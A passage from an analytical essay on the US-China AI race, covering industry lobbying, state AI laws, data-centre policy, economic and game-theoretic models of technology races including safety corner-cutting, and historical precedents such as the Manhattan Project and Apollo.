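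Private companies would have kept spending on AI without the Pentagon's contracts, although those contracts matter a lot to some suppliers. Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. CSET had estimated that the two governments spent similar amounts on AI research in 2018. Transformer reports that Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 and that Palantir secured contracts worth up to $10 billion. China is the main threat the Pentagon plans for, so it accounts for much of the extra military spending, but the war in Ukraine would have persuaded American generals to buy drones anyway.

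The AI budgets also leave out indirect support. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the large technology companies, complained to Congress that talk of a race had made both parties more willing to support AI. In a longer analysis, it says the race argument was first used to fend off regulation and later to justify subsidies, direct investment and export controls. The tax law of July 2025 is probably the most valuable support for companies building data centres, since it lets them deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. Republicans had wanted to make that deduction permanent since their 2017 tax cuts, so fear of China had little to do with it.

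### How companies use the argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim have studied how American technology companies invoke China in lobbying, and Liu summarised their findings in Transformer. Their history starts with Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in April 2018. Senators had summoned him because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if they restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, he had been trying to win over the Chinese government.

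Other companies used the argument against other bills. The AI Now Institute says it was one of the main arguments against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill, none of which Congress passed. But Congress has failed to pass a general privacy law for many years, partly because the parties disagree about whether it should override state laws and let people sue, so the argument about China probably didn't decide the outcome of the data protection law.

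*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often appealed to competition and hostility between countries. Some senators then adopted the link between lightly regulated AI and American values. Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended "precision regulation", rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. By May 2025, senators of both parties were discussing AI in the same competitive terms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican Ted Cruz saying that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell saying that "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, Sam Altman asked for regulation that "does not slow us down".

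Marc Andreessen, whose venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, says that policymakers who start out in favour of AI regulation change their tone when he brings up China, and begin saying that American companies need to succeed. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank that favours military restraint, reported his remarks. This is a lobbyist's account of his own success, but it is unusually frank. Hashim told the magazine that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works".

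The best-known campaign concerned SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The state legislature passed it anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. He did not give China as a reason. Responsible Statecraft notes that opponents also relied heavily on ordinary economic arguments. Newsom would have heard those even without competition from China, since many of the largest AI companies are based in California.

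OpenAI used the argument more broadly in its 2025 comments on the Action Plan. It mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every proposal to China, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and the freedom to train on copyrighted work. OpenAI got much of what it wanted on the first two. The plan did not change copyright law, although Trump said at its launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article and that China did not do so.

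The technology industry has since begun spending on elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates). It raised more than $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that it said would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs focused on state politics. It also funds the American Edge Project, which ran television and Facebook advertisements about the danger of losing the race to China.

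### Interest and belief

Some critics of the study will point out that its authors have funding ties. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Liu discloses this, and also that the foundation funds the centre where she works. But the foundation also funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that influenced the Biden administration's China policy, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. It has therefore supported both the case for holding China back and the best-known criticism of the race story.

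A record of what lobbyists said also cannot show how many decisions they changed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares their campaign to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. Government officials had their own reasons to see China as a military rival, and *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) gives them a larger role. This literature review finds that the idea of an AI cold war comes largely from officials and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security, while critics add that the idea serves technology companies and defence contractors.

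Many people who make the argument clearly believe it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in 2017 that an AI race between the two countries could create a "perfect storm" for safety catastrophes. By 2024 he was recommending that democracies scale up their AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* treats this as a reversal, but he may have decided that the race had become unavoidable and that he would rather his own side won. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which suggests that its concern is sincere.

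Someone can believe in the race with China and also profit from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to AGI, and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and power. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and reportedly now manages more than $1.5 billion. He seems to have invested in line with his argument, which gives him more reason to keep making it.

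Politicians act on the fear of China even when doing so costs companies money, which is the clearest sign that the fear is more than a lobbying device. The chip controls shut Nvidia out of much of China's huge market. Nvidia spent months lobbying for permission to sell, but in November 2026 the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip sales to that year's defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

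### States that passed laws anyway

The race argument has persuaded the White House much more than the states. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and supporters said differing state rules would help China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced that year and 131 enacted.

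California's SB 53 is among the most important state AI laws. Governor Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, Scott Wiener. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who disclose dangers. It does not require the testing that SB 1047 would have imposed, so opponents of the earlier bill partly succeeded.

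Trump responded to state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025, which he justified partly by saying that the United States was in a race with adversaries. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. About a week later, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to have safety plans and report incidents. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 over the objections of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies.

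Colorado's legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI Act after xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, but before any court had ruled. The new version, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, relies mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, says the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and local businesses disliked it, so the legislature might have weakened it even without federal pressure.

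Companies would want federal rules to override state AI laws even if China had no AI industry, because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty. CCIA argues for an override mostly on cost. Its economist estimates that it would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, almost all of it through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but the figure depends on his assumptions. At a December 2026 debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA's president talked about conflicting definitions and the burden on small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress had not. He opposes even a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

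That three-year period came from a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The version Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding certain obligations for developers, but would also require audits and incident reports for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed a change that would let stricter state laws stand. By the end of the month, Obernolte had not agreed, and Congress had not overridden any state's AI laws.

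### Power and data centres

Both Biden and Trump used the race to justify building data centres faster. In January 2025, in his last week in office, Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for very large data centres and required developers to supply clean power for them. In July, Trump replaced that order with his own, dropping the clean-power requirement and telling agencies to shorten environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, roughly what 80,000 homes use.

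Much of this would probably have happened without China. Republicans had wanted shorter environmental reviews for decades, mainly for pipelines, mines and power stations, and Congress had already limited the length of some reviews in 2023. AI companies were short of electricity regardless of what China did. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI had also threatened to move its business elsewhere if the government did not give it enough support, a threat that companies in any industry can make. But the rivalry made it easier for officials to treat private data centres as a national security issue, and for Democrats to support them as well.

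Federal orders also address only part of the problem, because most data centres stand on private land, where the developer needs local planning permission and a utility connection, and either can take longer than a federal review. In November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect other electricity customers from data centres' costs. That month voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. One of the new members, William Lawrence of Michigan, had campaigned mainly against a local data centre and called for a pause in AI development.

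## When does rivalry speed up a technology, in theory?

American and Chinese officials who call for speed assume that a rival makes a technology arrive sooner. Economists have modelled innovation races since the late 1970s, and in most of their models rivalry does have this effect. The gain is large when the rivals are close together, try different approaches and have their own equipment. It shrinks, and can vanish, when they pursue the same idea or share one stock of chips. The best-known models of an AI race are about how much safety the contestants give up, and are much less informative about speed.

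### Two laboratories with a 10 percent chance

Suppose a laboratory has a 10 percent chance each year of making a certain breakthrough. On average it will need 10 years. If a second laboratory with the same chance works independently, the average wait for the first success falls to 5 years. (This assumes that success can come at any moment. If each laboratory makes one attempt a year, the answer is 5.3 years, because sometimes both succeed in the same year and one success is wasted.)

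Each additional rival saves less time than the one before. A third laboratory cuts the wait from 5 years to 3.3, while a tenth saves only about six weeks.

The gain also depends on the laboratories trying different approaches. Suppose each approach has a 50 percent chance of being a dead end. Two laboratories that follow the same approach have a 50 percent chance of both failing, the same as one laboratory alone. If they follow different approaches, the chance that both fail drops to 25 percent.

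Even on a good path, rivals may be waiting for the same thing. Half of each laboratory's yearly chance of success might come from events that would let both succeed at once, such as the arrival of a better chip that both can buy. Two laboratories would then need 6.7 years on average to succeed, instead of 5. If their whole chance depended on such events, the second laboratory would save no time.

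Scarce chips have a similar effect. Suppose the first laboratory's 10 percent chance requires every chip available, and a rival takes half of them:

- If the chance of success is proportional to chips, each laboratory has 5 percent and the average wait is 10 years again.
- If returns diminish, so that four times the chips only double the chance (the ratio that Gan assumes for the pace of research), each has about 7 percent and the wait is about 7 years.
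- If the project needs more than half the chips to work at all, neither laboratory can succeed.

A rival that brings its own chips therefore speeds things up more reliably than one that competes for yours.

### Duplicated effort

The laboratories in these examples put in a fixed amount of effort. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, let firms choose how much to spend. Each firm pays for its research at the start, and spending more improves its chance of finishing early. The first to finish takes the whole prize. Loury found that each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, because its chance of winning falls, but that the innovation still arrives sooner. For example, if two firms each have a 10 percent chance of finishing per year, the average wait is 5 years. If a third firm enters and each firm's chance is then 8 percent, the wait falls to about 4.2 years.

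Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980) reformulated Loury's article so that firms pay as they go and stop once somebody wins. Under that assumption, each firm spends more when it has more rivals, partly because a crowded race is likely to be short and therefore cheaper to stay in. AI companies spend in both ways, paying for data centres largely in advance and for researchers month by month, so theory gives no clear answer about whether an extra rival makes each company spend more or less.

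The extra speed costs money. In Loury's model, each firm ignores how its own research lowers the other firms' chances of winning, so together they spend more than they would under a single owner. Too many firms also enter the race. In 1980, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz also concluded that competing firms can spend more on research in total than society would choose, because so much of it duplicates other firms' work.

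*Innovation*, a 2021 survey of the economics by Bryan and Williams, finds that races and the capture of rivals' customers can cause firms to overspend on research. This does not mean societies do too much research overall, because the survey also reports estimates that research is worth far more to society than to the firms that pay for it, at least twice as much in one case. The gap exists mainly because other people learn from the research for free.

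### Leaders, followers and copiers

In Loury's model, firms commit their money at the start and never find out how their rivals are doing. Christopher Harris and John Vickers, in papers from the 1980s, modelled races with several steps, in which each side can see the other's progress. They found that effort peaks when the rivals are level. A follower that falls far behind reduces its effort, since another step forward barely improves its chances, and the leader can then do the same. On this view, a distant rival does little to speed up progress at the frontier.

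Followers give up sooner when they can't leapfrog the leader. In their work on patents, Fudenberg and colleagues showed that such a follower may quit even when it is only slightly behind, leaving the leader with no one to race. If a follower can still overtake the leader with one discovery, both have reason to keep going.

In a related 2005 study of whole industries, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors used data on British firms' patents and found an inverted U, with innovation highest at a moderate level of competition. They argued that when firms are level, tougher competition makes them innovate to escape it. When one firm is well ahead, tougher competition reduces the profit a laggard can expect from catching up, so it tries less. As competition rises, more industries end up with a clear leader, and the discouraging effect on laggards eventually outweighs the incentive to escape. But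 Aghion's team studied competition for customers, and two governments competing for power may not behave the same way.

Copying weakens the leader's reason to hurry, because it reduces the advantage of finishing first. Suppose an AI system earns $10 billion a year if only one company has it, and $4 billion a year for each company if two have it. The winner makes $40 billion more than the follower if copying takes four years, but only $5 billion more if it takes six months. A company that expects quick copying might prefer to let another company pay for the discovery.

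But copying also spreads knowledge, which lets more people work on the next step. It brings the follower level with the leader again, which is when Harris and Vickers expect the most effort. The leader may have to keep innovating just to hold on to its $10 billion. When DeepSeek matched o1 four months after its release, OpenAI had less to gain from o1 and more reason to replace it. Bryan and Williams say theory alone cannot tell us whether monopolies or competitive markets innovate more, and copying helps show why.

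### The model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful and possibly dangerous. They described the teams with three quantities:

- **Capability (c)** is a team's skill at building AI. Each team draws it at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
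- **Safety (s)** is the level of precautions that a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **Enmity (e)** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds a rival's success.

The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

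Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

**No team knows any team's capability, including its own.** A laboratory can know its budget without knowing how hard AI will be. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

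**Each team knows only its own capability.** Weak teams cut the most corners because they have the most catching up to do. With two teams, a team with capability x chooses s = x/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1.

**Everyone knows everyone's capability.** Only the lead matters now. Call it Δ, and suppose there are two teams and the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with about that probability, so overtaking is worth s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The follower therefore yields if

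s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without losing, and so chooses s = min(1, Δ/e).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 percent. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can take full precautions. A bigger lead also reduces the risk. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 brings it down to 20 percent.

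The risks below come from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might draw.

| Maximum capability, μ | Enmity, e | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own, the risk can be higher or lower than if they know only their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk. But it can lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut corners.

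This model doesn't measure the pace of progress, because the score c − s determines who finishes first but not when, and nothing the teams do raises their capability. We could add timing by assuming that precautions take time. If full precautions took two years and partial ones proportionally less, a leader with a lead of 0.2 would finish about 19 months sooner at an enmity of 1 than it would with full precautions, and about 14 months sooner at 0.5. All of the time saved would come from doing less safety work, not from faster research.

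### When the better team can lose

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, assumes that the team with the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), the weaker side can win by luck. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88 percent chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of *Racing to the Precipice*.

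Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners on safety. Decisiveness also affects whether openness is safer than secrecy. When capabilities become public, two states may discover that they are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are close, in which case both skimp on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. In a simulation with strong enmity, openness was safer than secrecy until m, the measure of decisiveness, reached about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time.

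They suggest that decisiveness is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and rises towards the end. If so, sharing information about capabilities would be sensible early on and more dangerous later, but the rivals would have to agree on which stage they had reached.

The same formula shows why effort peaks when rivals are level. At m = 5, a state that moves from level to 0.1 ahead raises its chance of winning from 50 to 62 percent. A state that is 0.6 behind and narrows the gap by 0.1 raises its chance only from 5 to 8 percent.

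However, a wide gap does not always lower the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard waits until it catches up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is not very capable. If the rivals are bitter enemies, the laggard may not wait. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Stafford and co-authors in which a larger gap lowered the risk when enmity was low but raised it when enmity was high.

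### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

These models mostly assume that the sides are racing. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked when a country would choose to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected.

In the RAND model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one with fewer precautions. One of them is certain to develop AGI first, and it receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

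To take some invented numbers, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay at baseline** | 60 | 44 − c |
| **Accelerate** | 76 − c | 60 − c |

A country that accelerates alone gains 16 before subtracting c, the harm from the added danger. In general it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), and accelerating alone is worthwhile only if this is larger than c. If c is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and both countries end up with 50 when they could have had 60. If c is 30, neither wants to accelerate as long as the other holds back. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both accelerate.

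Whatever the value of c, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the rival's haste already exposes both countries to the full danger, so joining in adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two hasty projects might be more dangerous than one, which would give a careful country some reason to stay careful.

They also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose p is the chance that it does not arrive in a given round, and that each country earns C in the meantime if both stay at baseline, while a country that accelerates alone earns F. If countries stick to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when

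((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With the numbers above and c at 10, the bracket to the right of the multiplication sign equals 6. C then has to exceed F by about 0.7 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, and by 6 if the chance is 50 percent. Restraint therefore becomes much harder to sustain when AGI seems close.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is the same whether or not the countries accelerate. Accelerating changes who is likely to get there first and how dangerous the result is, but not the expected date. Abraham and colleagues mention that later work could relax this fixed probability. Their current model explains why countries might try to hurry, but it doesn't show that AGI would come any sooner. Gan's model of competing companies, by contrast, does include timing.

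Several writers think the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, calls it a stag hunt, a coordination game in which hunters catch a stag if they all cooperate but settle for rabbits if they don't trust each other. In this version, neither side gains or loses anything if both pause. If only one builds superintelligence, it gains W if it keeps control, but with probability q it loses control and everyone suffers a loss of D. Building alone then has a negative expected payoff if q is greater than W/(W + D). That threshold is 10 percent if D is nine times W, and 50 percent if they are equal.

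The payoff from losing the race does not appear in that threshold, because a country whose rival has paused has no race to lose. This is surprising, since fear of losing is the usual argument for racing. In the RAND model, even two careful countries are heading for AGI, and one of them will come second. So the two models differ mainly in whether "not racing" means stopping or going at a normal speed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also describes a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

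### Two states and many firms

Some assumptions in these models fit the United States and China fairly well. An AI that escaped control could harm both countries, as Armstrong and colleagues suppose. Capabilities are partly public and partly private, because companies publish test scores and release some models but keep others unreleased. Many of the people involved believe that the first prize is far larger than the second.

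The assumption that fits the AI race worst is that each country is a single player. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the choice of pace, but private companies choose most of their own research budgets and precautions. They also race each other at home, which reduces the effect of a foreign rival. If five American laboratories each have an independent 10 percent yearly chance of a breakthrough, the first breakthrough will take 2 years on average. Adding five Chinese laboratories with a 2 percent chance each shortens the wait to 1 year and 8 months. If there were only one American laboratory, the same five Chinese ones would cut the wait from 10 years to 5.

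These numbers are made up. Real laboratories are far from independent, since they read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and often use chips from the same few factories. That probably makes a foreign competitor's direct contribution even smaller.

A foreign rival may matter more for safety than its position in the race suggests. The formula s ≤ Δ/e can apply separately to each follower. Suppose an American leader is 0.1 ahead of another American company whose enmity is 0.25, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese company whose enmity is 1. The American follower limits the leader's safety to 0.4, but the Chinese one limits it to 0.3, so the rival that is further behind sets the limit. If the American follower's enmity were 0.5, its limit would be 0.2, and the Chinese company would make no difference.

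The safety models also hold each side's resources fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this by saying that technology races are usually too short for a country to increase its military budget much. But AI companies can raise their spending much faster, as their plans for 2026 show. In Loury's terms, any money that rivalry between states draws in would add laboratories and raise each one's chance of success, while secrecy and trade barriers would lower that chance.

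The RAND model gives both countries the same payoffs and the same beliefs about those payoffs. If Beijing cares more about diffusion than about being first, it loses less by coming second. Suppose China's B is 80 instead of 20, America's is still 20, and c is 10. China now gains only 4 from accelerating alone, less than the cost, so it would hold back if it expected the United States to hold back too. But the United States still gains 16, so it accelerates whatever China does. China must then bear the cost either way, and it gets 80 by accelerating and 76 by staying at baseline. It therefore accelerates too, although it would not have done so if the United States had held back.

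## What did earlier state rivalries do to the pace of technology?

Rivalry between states probably brought the atomic bomb and the Moon landing forward by years, but it seems to have done much less for machine intelligence when the United States and Japan competed over it in the 1980s. The main reason is probably that the earlier projects began with more of the knowledge they needed. In 1942 physicists could explain how a bomb would work, and in 1961 engineers could say roughly what a Moon rocket would need, but in 1983 nobody knew how to make a machine think.

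Any estimate of the time a rivalry saved is rough, because nobody can observe the same history without the rivalry. The best available comparisons are with the plans people had before they began to hurry, and with countries that developed the same technology with less urgency.

### The atomic bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin discovered that they could split uranium atoms. Physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. The American government moved slowly until British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The army took over the work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project, spent about $2 billion, and tested a bomb in July 1945.

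Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. Its army decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and its physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing how little the Germans had done. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed anyway. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned there was no German bomb, but almost nobody followed him.

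Britain's bomb program gives a rough idea of how much time the Americans saved by hurrying. Britain took nearly six years, from the government's decision to build a bomb in January 1947 to the first test in October 1952, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb and knew that it worked. The Americans had taken about three years without knowing whether a bomb was possible. Britain was also much poorer, so urgency does not explain the whole difference. But Congress seems unlikely to have paid $2 billion for an unproven weapon in peacetime, so without the war the bomb would probably have come several years later.

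General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gained some of this speed by funding several approaches at once. His engineers built plants for three methods of enriching uranium, and reactors to make plutonium. When the simplest bomb design turned out not to work with plutonium, the laboratory at Los Alamos switched to another. In the theory of innovation races, rivals speed up progress most when they try different approaches, but here a single government tried the different approaches itself. The hurry also did lasting damage. Tanks of radioactive waste later leaked at Hanford, the plutonium production site in Washington State, and the cleanup continues.

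### The hydrogen bomb and the missile gap

The Soviet Union was a real rival and built an atomic bomb faster than the Americans expected. It tested the bomb in August 1949, but the CIA had thought the most probable date was mid-1953. Spies, most importantly the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given the Soviets the American design.

In January 1950 President Truman responded by ordering work on a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. A panel of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer had advised against a crash programme. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to promise not to build one.

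Calculations in 1950 made it fairly clear that the leading design did not work. This was the main technical problem, and money could not solve it. Early in 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller thought of a different design, which the Americans tested in November 1952. Truman's order probably helped by putting more physicists on the problem, but nobody could have planned when the idea would come. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in 1953, and one with the more powerful two-stage design in 1955. The United States was therefore ahead by about three years on the hardest step. Since neither government tried Fermi and Rabi's proposal, we don't know whether it would have saved both of them the expense.

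The "missile gap" was an American overestimate of Soviet missile numbers. After Sputnik, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these forecasts by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had four, fewer than the United States had at the time.

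By then the American missile programme had contractors, bases and supporters in Congress, and the air force later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false alarm probably did more to increase the number of missiles than to improve the technology.

### Sputnik and Apollo

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) reports that American intelligence had expected a launch. But the public was alarmed, especially after an American satellite launch failed on live television that December. Congress created NASA in 1958. In May 1961, six weeks after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy promised to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade.

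The Soviet Union was ahead in some respects. It had more powerful rockets, which its engineers had designed to carry heavy nuclear warheads. But the Americans put a satellite into orbit less than four months after Sputnik, and the Soviet government did not formally commit to a Moon landing until 1964, three years after the United States did. Its Moon rocket then failed on all four test flights.

NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or from 0.9 percent of federal spending to 4.4 percent. By comparison, all federal research outside defence made up 1.5 percent of federal spending in 2020. NASA's contractors employed 30,500 people on its work in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965.

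Without competition from the Soviet Union, Congress would probably not have paid for a Moon landing for a long time, and nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972. In 1959 NASA planned a landing for some time after 1970, only slightly later than Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, but that plan had no funding.

NASA's funding began to fall before the first moon landing. Its share of federal spending was below 2 percent in 1970 and stayed between 0.75 and 1 percent from 1975 to the end of the century. The agency cancelled its last three planned moon landings. By 1988 its workforce, including contractors, had shrunk to about 52,000. The programme had also led to deaths. Three astronauts died in January 1967 when their capsule caught fire during a launch-pad test, while engineers were under pressure to meet Kennedy's deadline.

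### Did Apollo help the rest of the economy?

The published version of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) finds little sign that Apollo made American industry as a whole more inventive, though politicians who call for a new "moonshot" often assume it did.

NASA gave its contracts to firms that were already good at the work, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The two economists therefore needed a measure of who was good at space technology before NASA existed. They took descriptions of Soviet space technology from declassified CIA reports and looked for similar technology in American patents from before 1958. They used the matches to identify which industries in which counties had a head start, then compared the growth of these industries with that of others between 1947 and 1992.

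Kantor said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that the industries that received NASA's money grew by 35 to 50 percent relative to others. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties. The contractors hired more people and made more without becoming noticeably more productive. The effects were no larger by the late 1980s, when slow benefits should have appeared.

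Each dollar of NASA's spending added about 30 cents to local output, compared with 60 to 80 cents for ordinary government spending, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches. This estimate of the fiscal multiplier is the least secure part of the study, since the 2023 draft put it at 1.6. Both versions find no local gain in productivity, and both find that local and national effects were about the same size. Inventors moved towards the places that won contracts, but too few moved for one region's gain to have been mainly another's loss.

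Kantor argues that the programme "cobbled together ideas that were already existing" and sped up their development. On this view, rivalry brought about one achievement earlier but did not speed up technology in general.

That may be too harsh. The study covers only manufacturing in large urban counties and leaves out universities and NASA's own laboratories. Comparing counties also misses any benefit that reached all of them. For example, the Apollo guidance computer and Minuteman missile programs were among the first big buyers of integrated circuits, and cheaper chips eventually helped firms all over the country.

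### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason instead of just calculating. *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) describes the international response as the first AI arms race, and it is the closest precedent for today's rivalry.

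The Fifth Generation Computer project began in 1982. Its engineers bet on machines with many processors working in parallel and on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The government spent 54.15 billion yen (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

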